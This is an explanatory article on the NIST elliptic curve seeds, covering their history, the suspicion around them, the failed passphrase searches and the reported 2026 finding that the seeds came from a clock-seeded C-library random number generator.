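# How Claude traced the NIST elliptic curve seeds to a pseudorandom number generator

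## What are the NIST curve seeds, and why did people distrust them?

In October 2026, an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked out the origin of five unexplained numbers, known as seeds, in a widely used cryptographic standard. This took less than 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds are the output of an ordinary C-library random number function that somebody had initialized from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

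The seeds belong to five elliptic curves, P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, known as the NIST prime curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published them in January 2000 in FIPS 186-2, the federal standard for digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had generated them. P-256 and P-384 matter most today. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, which offered a prize for the seeds' origin, the cryptographer Valsorda pointed out that the certificates that secure much of the web rely on these two curves.

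### Signatures and curves

To use digital signatures, a signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it to a short digest, and then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. Only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature, so the signer cannot credibly disown it later.

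The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, or ECDSA, is the most widely used scheme of this kind built on elliptic curves. Scott Vanstone proposed it in 1992 in response to NIST's call for comments on an earlier signature scheme, according to *The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA)* by Johnson, Menezes and Vanstone. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted it in 1999 as ANSI X9.62, a standard for banks. NIST followed a year later with FIPS 186-2, which leaves the algorithm itself to X9.62 and adds a list of 15 recommended curves. The list has the five prime curves, five binary curves, which are built on a different kind of field and are rarely used, and five special curves, which NIST included for speed and which have no seed.

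Each prime curve is the set of solutions to an equation that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2000) gives as

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder of each result after dividing by p. Each solution (x, y) is a point on the curve. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and one extra point acts as zero. The −3 makes the arithmetic faster, and NIST chose the primes for the same reason. Once p and the −3 are fixed, curves differ only in the coefficient b.

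For example, let p be 11 and b be 1. The curve then has 17 points, counting the extra one. Take G = (0, 1) as the base point, the fixed point everybody starts from, and keep adding G to itself. The results are (5, 1), (6, 10), (10, 6), (4, 8) and so on, going through all 17 points in no visible order before the sequence repeats.

A private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point Q that results from adding up d copies of G, written Q = dG. Computing Q from d is quick even when d is enormous, because repeated doubling takes only a few hundred steps. Finding d from Q is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. With 17 points, anyone can solve it by hand. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) explains that the fastest general method takes a number of steps close to the square root of the number of points. P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so the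 method would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far out of reach for any conventional computer.

To sign a message with ECDSA, the signer picks a fresh secret number k, takes the x coordinate of kG as r, and computes s = (e + dr)/k modulo n, where e is the digest of the message and n is the number of points. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier, who knows Q but not d, computes (e/s)G + (r/s)Q, with the divisions also done modulo n. For a genuine signature this equals kG, so its x coordinate matches r. Anybody who could solve the discrete logarithm problem on the curve, as a rigged curve would allow, could compute d from the public key and sign as its owner.

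### From a seed to a curve

The discrete logarithm problem is generally hard on elliptic curves, but not on all of them. In 1997 the public learned of a very fast attack on curves that have exactly p points. Such curves are extremely rare and easy to avoid, but Koblitz and Menezes write that members of the standards bodies wondered what other weak classes might turn up. The ANSI committee therefore decided to include some randomly generated curves, because a random curve is unlikely to belong to any special class, even an undiscovered one.

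Somebody then had to produce the curves, which was hard in 1997. You have to count a curve's points to know that it avoids the known attacks, and Koblitz and Menezes say that doing this for curves of this size was then "a formidable challenge". Checking a count that somebody else supplies is fast. An NSA representative on the committee offered to provide suitable curves.

The committee did not have to accept whatever coefficients the agency handed over. X9.62 laid down a procedure that derives b from a seed by way of SHA-1, a hash function that turns any input into 160 scrambled bits and that nobody knows how to run in reverse. FIPS 186-2 reprints the procedure. For a prime curve it goes like this:

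1. Choose a 160-bit string. This is the seed.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-1. Since 160 bits are too few for any of the five curves, add 1 to the seed and hash again, as often as necessary, and join the pieces. For P-256 that means the last 95 bits of the first hash followed by all 160 bits of the second, 255 in total.
3. Read the result as a number c and find a b that satisfies b²c = −27 (mod p). This settles b except for its sign. If no such b exists, or if the resulting curve is degenerate, return to step 1.
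4. Count the points on the curve. If the count is unsuitable, return to step 1 with another seed.

For the NIST prime curves, "suitable" means above all that the number of points is prime. If that number splits into small factors, an attacker can split the discrete logarithm problem into smaller problems. In the example with p = 11, the curve with b = 1 passes because it has 17 points, while the curve with b = 3 is rejected because it has 16.

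Most seeds fail. Valsorda's rule of thumb is that one in 192 works for the smallest of the five curves and one in 521 for the largest, because the number of points on a curve is close to p and primes are sparse among numbers of that size. Whoever made the curves must therefore have tried hundreds or thousands of seeds for each one, and had some routine for producing the next seed.

The standard prints the winning seed beside each curve. For P-256 it is

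C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90

in hexadecimal notation, where each digit stands for four bits. NIST also printed a short checking routine. Anyone can hash this seed, rebuild c, and confirm that the published b satisfies the equation in step 3.

### What "verifiably random" guarantees

Cryptographers called curves made this way "verifiably random". The idea came from a dispute over the first draft of NIST's older signature scheme. Critics objected that a central authority could hand out primes it had deliberately built to be weak. Johnson and colleagues describe how NIST responded with a method for generating the primes "verifiably at random", which was meant to prevent this. The seeded hash applies the same protection to curves.

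The check gives some protection. A dishonest designer who wanted to use a particular weak curve, with a particular b, could pass the check only with a seed that SHA-1 turns into that b. Finding one would mean running SHA-1 backwards. So nobody chose the NIST coefficients directly.

But the designer can work forwards. Imagine an agency that secretly knows how to break one curve in a million. It runs the procedure over and over, collects about a million usable curves, tests each against its secret attack, and publishes the seed of one that breaks. That seed passes the public check as easily as an honest one would, and the standard contains no trace of the discarded million. (Whether an agency could plausibly have known of so large a class of weak curves is a question on which most specialists sided with the NSA.)

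Some cryptographers thought the label misleading. The check verifies "merely a hash computation", the BADA55 Research Team wrote, and the curves would pass it even if their seeds involved no randomness. To show how much freedom this leaves, the team generated about 250 curves of its own by the same kind of method. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014), written as a mock manual for saboteurs, sets out the team's case at length. Daniel Bernstein had designed a competing curve, Curve25519, so he was not neutral, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. NIST's own wording is more careful than the label. In FIPS 186-2, NIST calls the curves "pseudo-random" and tells the user to begin with "an arbitrary 160-bit string".

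The usual way to close this gap is to start from a number that plainly leaves no room for choice, such as the opening digits of π. Cryptographers call this a "nothing up my sleeve" number. A mailing-list contributor writing as Nemo (2013), in *Seed values for NIST curves*, read the NIST procedure as an attempt at such a construction. The attempt falls short because a reader can trace b back only to the seed, which is 40 hexadecimal digits that look arbitrary.

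### The NSA's silence and Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). When the security engineer Steve Weis filed a freedom-of-information request, NIST replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents, according to the correspondence in his *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best available account was a second-hand recollection that an NSA mathematician had hashed a joking English sentence and then forgotten the wording. The 2026 finding refutes that account.

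For more than a decade this bothered few people. The NSA's role in cryptographic standards had drawn suspicion before, much of it from commercial rivals. In the 1990s, supporters of RSA, the older and then dominant public-key system, accused the agency of hiding a back door in the first NIST signature scheme, but nobody ever found one. The agency's support for elliptic curves was unusual. At an ANSI meeting in December 1995, where the safety of the new systems was in dispute, the NSA's normally silent representative left the room to make a phone call, then returned and announced that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for communications among all US government agencies. Koblitz and Menezes, who tell the story, say that people were stunned.

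Distrust of the seeds grew because of a different standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator built on elliptic curves. The NSA developed it in the early 2000s and NIST standardized it in 2007, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*. The generator relies on two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, and is secure only if nobody knows which multiple of P gives Q. Anyone who knows that multiple can predict the generator's output, and with it the secret keys that other people's software makes from that output. The standard specified P and Q without explaining where they came from.

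Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, drew attention to the danger in 2007. The generator was also roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives in the same standard, and it seemed doubtful that anybody would use it. Then, on 5 September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had put a back door in the generator. In December of that year, Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA ten million dollars to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its software toolkits. According to Koblitz and Menezes, users could in principle generate their own P and Q, but a product could pass the government's certification only with the points that the NSA had suggested.

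As with the curve seeds, the NSA had contributed unexplained constants to a NIST standard on elliptic curves, and here the constants had turned out to hide a back door. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, declared that he no longer trusted the curve constants. IamTheRealMike reported in *Are the NIST Standard Elliptic Curves Back-doored?*, on the technology site Slashdot, that people then tried to reproduce the process behind them "and found it cannot be done". That slightly overstates the problem, because anyone could generate the curves from the seeds, but nobody could reproduce how the seeds themselves were produced.

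Whoever sets Q as a multiple of P in Dual_EC_DRBG knows a secret number that opens the back door and that outsiders cannot feasibly compute. Choosing a curve seed, however, gives no similar advantage. The seed is a public input to a public hash, and a weak curve would be weak for anyone who discovered the weakness, including the foreign services against which the NSA was supposed to protect American users. Valsorda even found the Dual_EC_DRBG precedent reassuring, because it had looked wrong to specialists at once and companies had to be paid to use it, which suggested to him that the NSA was not very good at back doors.

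Most people who worked with the curves reasoned similarly. Valsorda (2026) writes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that "there were no serious concerns among practitioners" even before the discovery, and that the fear was mostly outside the profession. Anthropic also began its announcement by saying that most researchers already trusted the curves.

It is less clear how much the suspicion reduced the curves' use. The mathematician John D. Cook, who calls the NIST curves exonerated in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026), believes that it held back their adoption. Koblitz and Menezes, writing in 2015, saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves as a whole. Both views can be right, because cryptographers mainly reacted by proposing other elliptic curves as replacements. Koblitz and Menezes saw no plausible reason to mistrust the NIST curves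 but still thought it preferable to move to others, partly "to keep everybody happy" and partly because the newer designs had technical advantages.

### How a computer makes an arbitrary number

Step 1 of the procedure calls for an arbitrary 160-bit string, and the failure rate is so high that the person running it needs thousands of them. A programmer in 1997 would naturally have used a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value into a long sequence of numbers. The numbers look random, but the same starting value always gives the same sequence. Between outputs, the generator keeps a number in memory, called its state, which determines everything it produces later.

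The linear congruential generator is one of the oldest and simplest designs. It multiplies the state by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third constant. A toy version multiplies by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits, which are the remainder after dividing by 100. Starting from 42, the first step gives 21 × 42 + 7 = 889, so the new state is 89. The next states are 76, 03, 70, 77, 24 and 11. The sequence goes through all 100 values from 00 to 99 before it returns to 42.

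Practical generators of this type often output only part of their state. Suppose the toy version outputs just the tens digit. A user who starts it from 42 then sees 8, 7, 0, 7, 7, 2, 1. The digit 7 appears three times, followed by 0, then 7, then 2, because the hidden units digit was different each time. The list looks random to the user, but anyone who knows the rule and the starting value can write it all down in advance.

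The C-library functions lrand48 and drand48 share a linear congruential generator with a 48-bit state. lrand48 returns 31 bits at a time, and drand48 returns a fraction between 0 and 1. The generator would be an unsafe source of private keys, since an attacker who recovers the state can compute every key that follows. This predictability does no harm by itself for curve seeds, because they were always going to be public. People distrusted the seeds because somebody might have picked them deliberately.

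Programmers also call the generator's starting value a seed, but it is different from a curve's 160-bit seed. Programs often take the starting value from the computer's clock so that each run gives a new sequence. Unix systems keep time as a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Valsorda lists the timestamp 871696354, which is 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 in Universal Time, for the sequence containing the P-256 seed. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 combined, so a generator started from the clock in those years can produce at most about 63 million different sequences, whereas a freely chosen 160-bit seed can take any of roughly 10⁴⁸ values.

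## What was known about the seeds' origin before October 2026?

People questioned the seeds almost as soon as the curves appeared. In 1999 the cryptographer Michael Scott objected that the NSA could have tried seeds until one gave a curve it knew how to break. He suggested taking the coefficients from the digits of π, and wondered why the NSA had not: "Do they want to be distrusted?" In 2005 Brainpool, a group that published its own set of curves, called the missing explanation a "major issue". *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (Bernstein and Lange, 2024) recounts both complaints. NIST still offered no explanation in 2014, when it stated in slides for the Crypto conference that the NSA had generated the curves and that the provenance of the seeds was "not described" (NIST, 2014).

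### The Solinas emails

The first direct account came a few weeks later from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied the curves to the standards bodies. In July 2014, after Daniel Bernstein and his colleagues had put their mock manual for saboteurs online, Solinas wrote to Bernstein under the subject line "Greetings from evil Jerry". He said he had enjoyed the paper and could now cross becoming an evil internet meme off his bucket list. On 6 September Bernstein asked him where the seeds for P-256 and the other curves had come from.

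Solinas answered ten days later. He wrote that "we" had built all the seeds by hashing a humorous message, and he thought they had used SHA-1. They could not remember the exact message or how they had hashed it. He thought this was a pity, because the details would have proved their innocence.

In June 2015 Bernstein returned to the subject and offered some computer time for a search. Someone named Kevin had since told him that the message resembled "Jerry will get a raise". Most seeds fail, so the NSA would have needed many, and Bernstein wanted to know whether it had made them from one message by attaching a counter or by hashing repeatedly.

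With a counter, the program would hash something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise 1", test the resulting 160 bits as a seed, and go on to "Give Bob and Jerry a raise 2" if the curve was unsuitable. The sentence is then two hashes away from the curve, because the standard's own procedure hashes the seed again. With repeated hashing, the program would hash the sentence once, then hash each result in turn until one worked as a seed, which usually puts the sentence hundreds of hashes away from the curve.

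Solinas believed there had been a counter. He recalled the wording only roughly. It may have been "Bob and Jerry rule" or a request to give the two of them a raise. Bob was Bob Reiter, who had written the code and did not remember the details either. They had looked for archives from the time and found none, and Solinas said they "really didn't think it would ever matter."

This is the closest thing to first-hand testimony that anyone obtained, but Solinas was describing a program that a colleague had written 17 years earlier. He wrongly stated, without hedging, that the seeds came from a humorous message, though he hedged on its wording, the hash function and the counter.

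Solinas's account also conflicted with the official one. SEC 2, an industry standard that copied the curves in 2000, describes repeatedly selecting a random seed. Bernstein and Lange point out that readers would not understand "a random seed" to mean a joke with a counter attached. SEC 2 turned out to be more accurate than his memory, at least if the output of a generator started from the clock counts as random.

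### How the story spread

Until Bernstein and Lange published the emails in 2024, most cryptographers heard the passphrase story by word of mouth. According to correspondence he published, Steve Weis could say only that a "Dr. Jerry (or Gerald) Solinas" from the NSA might have been involved when he filed his freedom-of-information request with NIST. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, Weis published an article collecting what he had learned about the seeds. Valsorda, who based his bounty on the article, called it well researched and recommended it to anyone planning to take up the search.

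The version that people repeated most is in Valsorda's announcement, which quotes an unnamed person who had heard the story from Solinas. According to this person, Solinas said the seed was something like the SHA-1 hash of "Jerry deserves a raise." He then got a new or upgraded machine and lost the exact phrase. When the controversy began, he tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. This second-hand report is the main source for the change of machine and for Solinas's own failed search, though his email about missing archives fits with it.

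In another version, the string was "Give Jerry a raise". *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) quotes this version from a commentator who acknowledged repeating a recent rumor. In this version, Solinas wanted to reconstruct the seeds so that NIST could show they were harmless, and only then discovered that he had forgotten the string.

The versions differ over the wording and over whether the sentence mentioned Bob. They agree that there was a joke about a raise or about who was in charge, and this agreement may have made the story look better supported than it was. As far as anyone can tell, the three people who told it were all repeating Solinas's memory, so their accounts don't corroborate each other.

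### The bounty of October 2023

Valsorda announced his prize on 5 October 2023, according to Cook. It began at $8,192 and rose to $12,288 as eleven other people contributed. The amount would triple to $36,864 if the winner gave it to an American charity. Half of the prize would go to the first person to explain at least one of the five seeds of the NIST prime curves, and the other half to the first to explain all five.

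A claimant had to send in the "pre-seeds", the inputs that somebody had hashed to get the seeds. Valsorda presented this as a job for password crackers. A website typically stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who steals the hashes cannot run the hash function backwards, but can guess a likely password, hash it, and see whether the result is on the list. Crackers do this with enormous numbers of guesses, and they have become good at predicting what people type. They could treat the five seeds as stolen hashes and sentences about Jerry as the likely passwords. SHA-1 suited this approach because computers can calculate it extremely fast.

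A searcher who guessed the right sentence would still have needed its exact format, since changing a single character gives an unrelated SHA-1 result. Valsorda listed some of the possibilities. The sentence might or might not end with a full stop or a line break. The counter might be binary, or decimal with or without leading zeros, and it might come after the full stop or somewhere else. There might be one sentence for all the curves or a different one for each, possibly including the curve's name or size. P-192 and P-256 had already appeared as examples in ANSI X9.62, so their seeds could have come from a different sentence than the other three.

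He also recommended testing each guess against ten seeds that carried no prize, five from other example curves in the ANSI standard and five from the binary curves. The extra comparisons took very little computation, and a match with any of these seeds would have revealed the format.

The counter seemed easy to bound. Valsorda assumed that about one seed in 256 gives a usable curve of P-256's size. On that assumption, the chance that 1,175 seeds in a row fail is (255/256)¹¹⁷⁵, or about 1%, so the counter for P-256 was 99% likely to be below 1,175. The corresponding limit for P-521, the largest curve, was 2,400.

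The P-256 seed was number 1,842 in its sequence, partly because whoever made the curve had passed over an earlier seed, number 876, that would also have worked. The estimate was also somewhat optimistic. It allowed for the need to find a prime number of points, but not for the roughly half of all seeds that fail earlier, in step 3 of the standard's procedure, because no suitable b exists. So even if the seed had come from a sentence with a counter, a searcher who guessed the sentence correctly but stopped at 1,175 could have missed the match.

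Valsorda later added two alternatives to the counter. One was repeated hashing, which Bernstein had asked Solinas about eight years earlier. The other was that the software had hashed the sentence once and then kept adding 1 to the result until a seed worked, much as ANSI X9.62 does when it stretches a seed to the length of a large curve. Each published seed would then be slightly larger than the hash of the sentence, so Valsorda counted down from the published seeds to make a list of about 12,000 targets, which he supplied to searchers. A searcher could get the same effect by comparing only the first 16 of the 20 bytes, which a small addition almost never changes.

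### What a sentence would have proved

Many people expected that finding the sentence would end the argument. An October 2023 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, with Weis as a guest, included the prediction that "nobody serious" would worry about the seeds' origin once somebody found an intelligible English string behind them. The commentator Schneier quoted thought such a discovery would be a devastating blow to the theory of malicious curves.

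Bernstein and Lange disagreed, and said that recovering the sentence would be no evidence of innocence, because a designer has a great many English sentences to choose from. Their example was a request for a raise or a bonus. In an office of 20 people with different names, there are 1,330 ways to name two or three of them in alphabetical order. Bob could be "Bob", "Bob Reiter" or "Robert W. Reiter, Jr.", and the raise could be big, large, giant, massive or enormous. The request could start with "please" and end with "today". With the choices of punctuation, capitals and counter format, this comes to far more than a billion messages. An agency that could break one curve in a billion could therefore have tried messages until one of them produced a curve it could break.

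They are right about the arithmetic, but a short, natural sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise." would still have been some evidence, because a designer who had searched through a billion sentences would probably have ended up with an awkward one. Nobody could have quantified that evidence, though. Valsorda conceded in his announcement that an English sentence would not completely rule out the designer having had room to choose. His main aim was to clear up a doubt that was hurting good cryptography.

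### Why the search failed

Nobody could find the sentence because it did not exist. The seeds had come straight from a random number generator, without any hashing.

More computing power would not have helped. A single modern graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so it could try a billion sentences with 2,400 counter values each, or 2.4 trillion hashes, in four minutes. But there are about 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit values, so the chance that any of these hashes would match one of the 15 seeds by accident is less than one in 10³⁴. Every search would have found nothing, and the searcher could not have known whether the theory was wrong or the right sentence had not yet been tried.

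The theory also discouraged people from examining the seeds. SHA-1 output has no visible pattern, so anyone who believed the seeds were hashes had no reason to look for one.

Valsorda warned searchers that human memory is "notoriously fallible" and that some details in the second-hand recollections might be wrong. Even so, every format he suggested started from a sentence. But he did not care how people found the answer, whether by brute force, clever guessing, tracking down former NSA employees or recovering an old backup. In October 2026 he paid the full bounty for a solution that contained no pre-seeds in the sense he had meant.

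Others besides Solinas had also tried and failed by then. Bernstein and Lange hashed many messages of the kind he had described, varying the details, until they gave up and "moved the computers to more productive projects". They had heard of more recent attempts by others, apparently all unsuccessful. People at Anthropic had also searched for the humorous sentence and found nothing, according to Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Weis was later on the Anthropic team that claimed the bounty.

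## Which generator and which inputs produced the seeds?

Each of the ten seeds for prime curves is determined by the time, to the second, when someone started a program and by the number of attempts the program had made when it reached that seed. Five of the seeds belong to the NIST prime curves and five to other example curves in ANSI X9.62.

Valsorda, who wrote his own version of the program, describes a very short recipe:

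1. Read the clock as a Unix timestamp and pass it to srand48, the C-library function that sets the generator's starting state.
2. Call the generator 20 times and take one byte, or eight bits, from each call. The 20 bytes form a 160-bit candidate.
3. Run the X9.62 procedure with the candidate as the seed, and see whether the resulting curve passes.
4. If the curve fails, return to step 2 and take the next 20 bytes. If it passes, keep the candidate as the seed. To get another curve of the same size, carry on from the same place.

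The program does not restart the generator between candidates, so the timestamp and the position in the run are enough to identify a seed.

From step 3 onwards, the procedure matches what everyone had assumed. In the passphrase story, an extra hash came before those steps. There was no such hash, so Claude could recognize the generator from patterns in the seeds' bits.

### The 48-bit generator

POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, specifies the generator exactly. If X is the current state, the next state is

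(25214903917 × X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

This rule is like the toy generator's, but it keeps the last 48 binary digits, so the state can take about 281 trillion values.

A Unix timestamp from the 1990s fits into 32 bits, which leaves 16 bits of the state to fill. srand48 puts the timestamp in the upper 32 bits and always puts the same constant, 13070, in the lower 16. If t is the timestamp, the starting state is therefore

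65536 × t + 13070

For P-256, t is 871696354 and the starting state is 57,127,492,268,814. Applying the rule once gives 194,050,012,893,441. The program receives only the library function's return value, not this state itself. The function is called lrand48 in some accounts and drand48 in others.

drand48 returns the state divided by 2⁴⁸, which is about 0.6894 after the first step of the P-256 run. lrand48 drops the last 17 bits of the state and returns the rest as a whole number, here 1,480,484,107.

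To get a byte from drand48, a programmer would normally multiply the fraction by 256 and drop everything after the decimal point. That gives 176, or B0 in hexadecimal. Keeping only the top eight of the 31 bits from lrand48 also gives 176. The two methods produce the same seeds, so nobody can tell from the seeds which function the program called.

Valsorda calls the generator drand48, while Anthropic calls it lrand48, according to Owen. Neither explains the choice. Valsorda was interested in the prime curves, where the program took a byte at a time. Anthropic also explained most of the binary curves, whose seeds look like whole lrand48 outputs written one after another, so someone who wants one name for both groups would choose lrand48.

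### When the runs started

The five NIST prime curves come from five different runs:

| Curve | Timestamp passed to srand48 | Date and time (UTC) | Candidate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139 |
| P-521 | 871002724 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136 |
| P-256 | 871696354 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842 |
| P-384 | 872952608 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688 |
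| P-224 | 891607927 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026 |

The timestamp 871696354 is the number of seconds since the start of 1 January 1970. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the timestamp equals 10,089 days and 6,754 seconds, which gives 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

From that moment the P-256 program drew bytes in blocks of 20. The first 1,841 blocks took 36,820 calls to the generator and led to no published curve. Most of them failed the standard's tests, though block 876 would have passed. Calls 36,821 to 36,840 then produced the seed that NIST printed, which starts with the bytes C4, 9D, 36, 08 and ends with 90. The generator's patterns do not carry over into the coefficient b because SHA-1 scrambles them.

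These starting values are almost certainly real clock readings. srand48 accepts about 4.3 billion 32-bit values, which cover 136 years when read as seconds. 1997 and 1998 together make up 1/68 of that span. The ten prime-curve seeds come from six runs. If the runs had started from arbitrary 32-bit numbers, the chance of all six numbers falling in those two years would be about one in 100 billion.

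The start times are also plausible, since a programmer might well leave a slow calculation running on an idle machine overnight or over a weekend. If the computer was at NSA headquarters in Maryland and its clock was right, the P-192 run began on a Sunday morning, the P-384 run on a Saturday morning, and the P-521 and P-256 runs between nine and ten in the evening. Drawing random numbers took almost no time, but counting points was slow, though Valsorda notes that off-the-shelf software can now do it in minutes.

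The dates show that P-192 came first, the three largest NIST curves followed within about three weeks in August, and P-224 came seven months later. The curves were therefore not made as a set in order of size.

### The ANSI curves

ANSI X9.62 contains seven example curves over prime fields. Two of them are P-192 and P-256, which the banking standard calls prime192v1 and prime256v1. The other five are prime192v2 and prime192v3, which use the same prime p as P-192, and prime239v1, prime239v2 and prime239v3, which use a 239-bit prime. All five come from two runs in May 1997:

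| Run started (UTC) | Timestamp | Published curves, with candidate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | 863711343 | prime239v1 (2,185), prime239v2 (2,320), prime239v3 (3,048) |
| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 863966734 | P-192 (139), prime192v3 (5,228), prime192v2 (6,013) |

P-192 shares its run with two of the ANSI curves. The program found the P-192 seed at candidate 139, then tried another 5,874 candidates to find the seeds for the two ANSI curves. The remaining four NIST curves each have their own run.

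Version 3 of the prime192 curves was found nearly 800 candidates before version 2, so the numbering in the standard evidently does not follow the order of discovery. This small detail suggests that someone handled the finished curves before they reached the standard.

### An extra rule

Valsorda found that the program also rejected some curves that X9.62 would have allowed. It rejected any curve whose number of points, n, had more binary digits than p.

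This can happen because n can differ from p + 1 by up to twice the square root of p, a bound proved by Helmut Hasse. For P-521, p is 2⁵²¹ − 1, so p + 1 is 2⁵²¹, the smallest number with 522 binary digits. About half of all curves over this prime have an n larger than 2⁵²¹, and the program rejected them.

For P-256 the rule makes no difference. Its p is about 2²²⁴ below 2²⁵⁶, and n can differ from p by only about 2¹²⁹, which is far too little to give n an extra digit.

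The program allowed n to be larger than p, as Valsorda shows with prime239v2, where n exceeds p but still fits into 239 bits. The most likely purpose of the length limit was convenience, since private keys can be almost as large as n and a programmer would want to store them in the same space as the coordinates of a point. For P-192, P-224 and P-384, whose sizes are multiples of 32, one extra bit would take up another 32-bit word.

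Even with this rule, the six runs contain eleven unpublished candidates that should have been acceptable, and their omission is still unexplained.

### The binary curves

The five binary curves in FIPS 186-2 use fields in which numbers are strings of bits, added without carrying. The seed does the same job there, but the standard uses the stretched hash directly as b, without solving an equation. These curves always have an even number of points, so NIST looked for curves where that number was twice a prime instead of a prime.

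Their seeds also follow a slightly different recipe. NIST prints each seed as five groups of eight hexadecimal digits, or five 32-bit words. The seed of B-233 is

74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3

Every group starts with a digit below 8, so the first of its 32 bits is zero. The same is true of B-283, B-409 and B-571. This pattern would appear if the program had copied whole lrand48 outputs into the seed, because lrand48 returns only 31 bits and leaves the top bit of a 32-bit word zero. A candidate for a binary curve would then have needed five calls to the generator instead of 20.

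According to Owen, these four seeds trace back to starting values that correspond to dates in February 1984. These can't literally be the dates when the seeds were generated, because Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller first proposed using elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985, and SHA-1 dates from 1995.

Doubling the values gives timestamps from 17 April 1998. In Universal Time, that day runs from timestamp 892771200 to 892857600. Halving these numbers gives 446385600 and 446428800, which are noon on 23 February 1984 and midnight at the end of that day. Any timestamp from 17 April 1998 therefore becomes a time in the second half of 23 February 1984 when divided by two.

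Owen reports Anthropic's suggestion that the program may have halved the clock reading before passing it to srand48. This is a guess, since nobody has found the program, and no one has offered a reason why a programmer would do it. But it is a good guess, because two is the smallest factor anyone would try and the resulting date is plausible, falling exactly two weeks after the start of the P-224 run.

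If the program halved the timestamps using integer division, it dropped the remainder, so two consecutive seconds would have produced the same seeds. The doubled timestamps could then be one second too early.

Claude failed to trace only one seed, that of B-163, the smallest binary curve, according to *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ, которую не могли разгадать* (Antipov, 2026). Valsorda's postscript therefore slightly overstates the result when it credits the Anthropic team with working out the seeds of the binary curves.

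The B-163 seed is visibly different from the other four. It reads

85E25BFE 5C86226C DB12016F 7553F9D0 E693A268

and three of its five groups start with 8 or a higher digit. So it cannot consist of five whole lrand48 outputs. The recipe for the prime curves, with one byte from each call, would be the obvious alternative, but Claude had already used that recipe to explain ten other seeds and would presumably have noticed if it fitted here. The seed may come from a different program or from a source other than a C-library generator. Since very little software uses B-163, the gap has few practical consequences.

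### The base points

A seed fixes the curve but not the base point G. NIST prints the coordinates of G for each curve but gives no seed for them.

Finding a base point is easy. When the number of points is prime, as it is for all ten prime curves, adding any point except the one that acts as zero to itself repeatedly will reach all the others. The designer can pick a random number x, compute x³ − 3x + b, and check whether the result has a square root modulo p. If it does, that square root is the y coordinate. About half of all x values pass. So a designer who chooses a base point honestly needs a source of random numbers, just as for a seed.

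Owen reports that the base points of six curves come from the random number generator in FreeLIP, a library by the mathematician Arjen Lenstra for calculating with very large integers. Anthropic says that nobody had explained the base point of any NIST curve before. The six curves date from May 1997 and include P-192. This matches the two May runs, which produced three curves with a 192-bit prime and three with a 239-bit prime.

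The programmer would have needed an arithmetic library such as FreeLIP to work with 192-bit coordinates, because the integers built into C had 32 bits on a typical computer of the time. FreeLIP also came with its own random number generator. The programmer seems to have used the C library's generator for the seeds and FreeLIP's for the points.

Antipov points out that the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 remain unexplained. Two of these curves are the ones that matter most, but an unexplained base point is much less worrying than an unexplained seed, because choosing the base point carefully does not make private keys easier to compute.

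To see why, suppose an agency has picked a special point H and can solve the discrete logarithm problem whenever H is the base point. It can then solve the problem for every other base point on the same curve. Given a public key Q = dG, it finds how many copies of H add up to Q and how many add up to G, then divides the first number by the second to get d.

The curve with 17 points and G = (0, 1) is a small example of this. Suppose H = (5, 1), which is 2G, and the public key is Q = (10, 6). Two copies of H make Q. Nine copies of H make G, because they equal 18 copies of G, and 17 copies of G add up to zero. The agency divides 2 by 9 modulo 17 and gets the private key, 4, because 9 × 4 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17.

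If some base point on a curve allowed this, the curve would be weak, and choosing G honestly would not protect anyone. So the concern is the coefficient b and its seed.

The comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG fails here too, because a secret relation would need two fixed points and ECDSA has only one. FIPS 186-2 also describes the printed base points as samples and says that users may want to generate their own.

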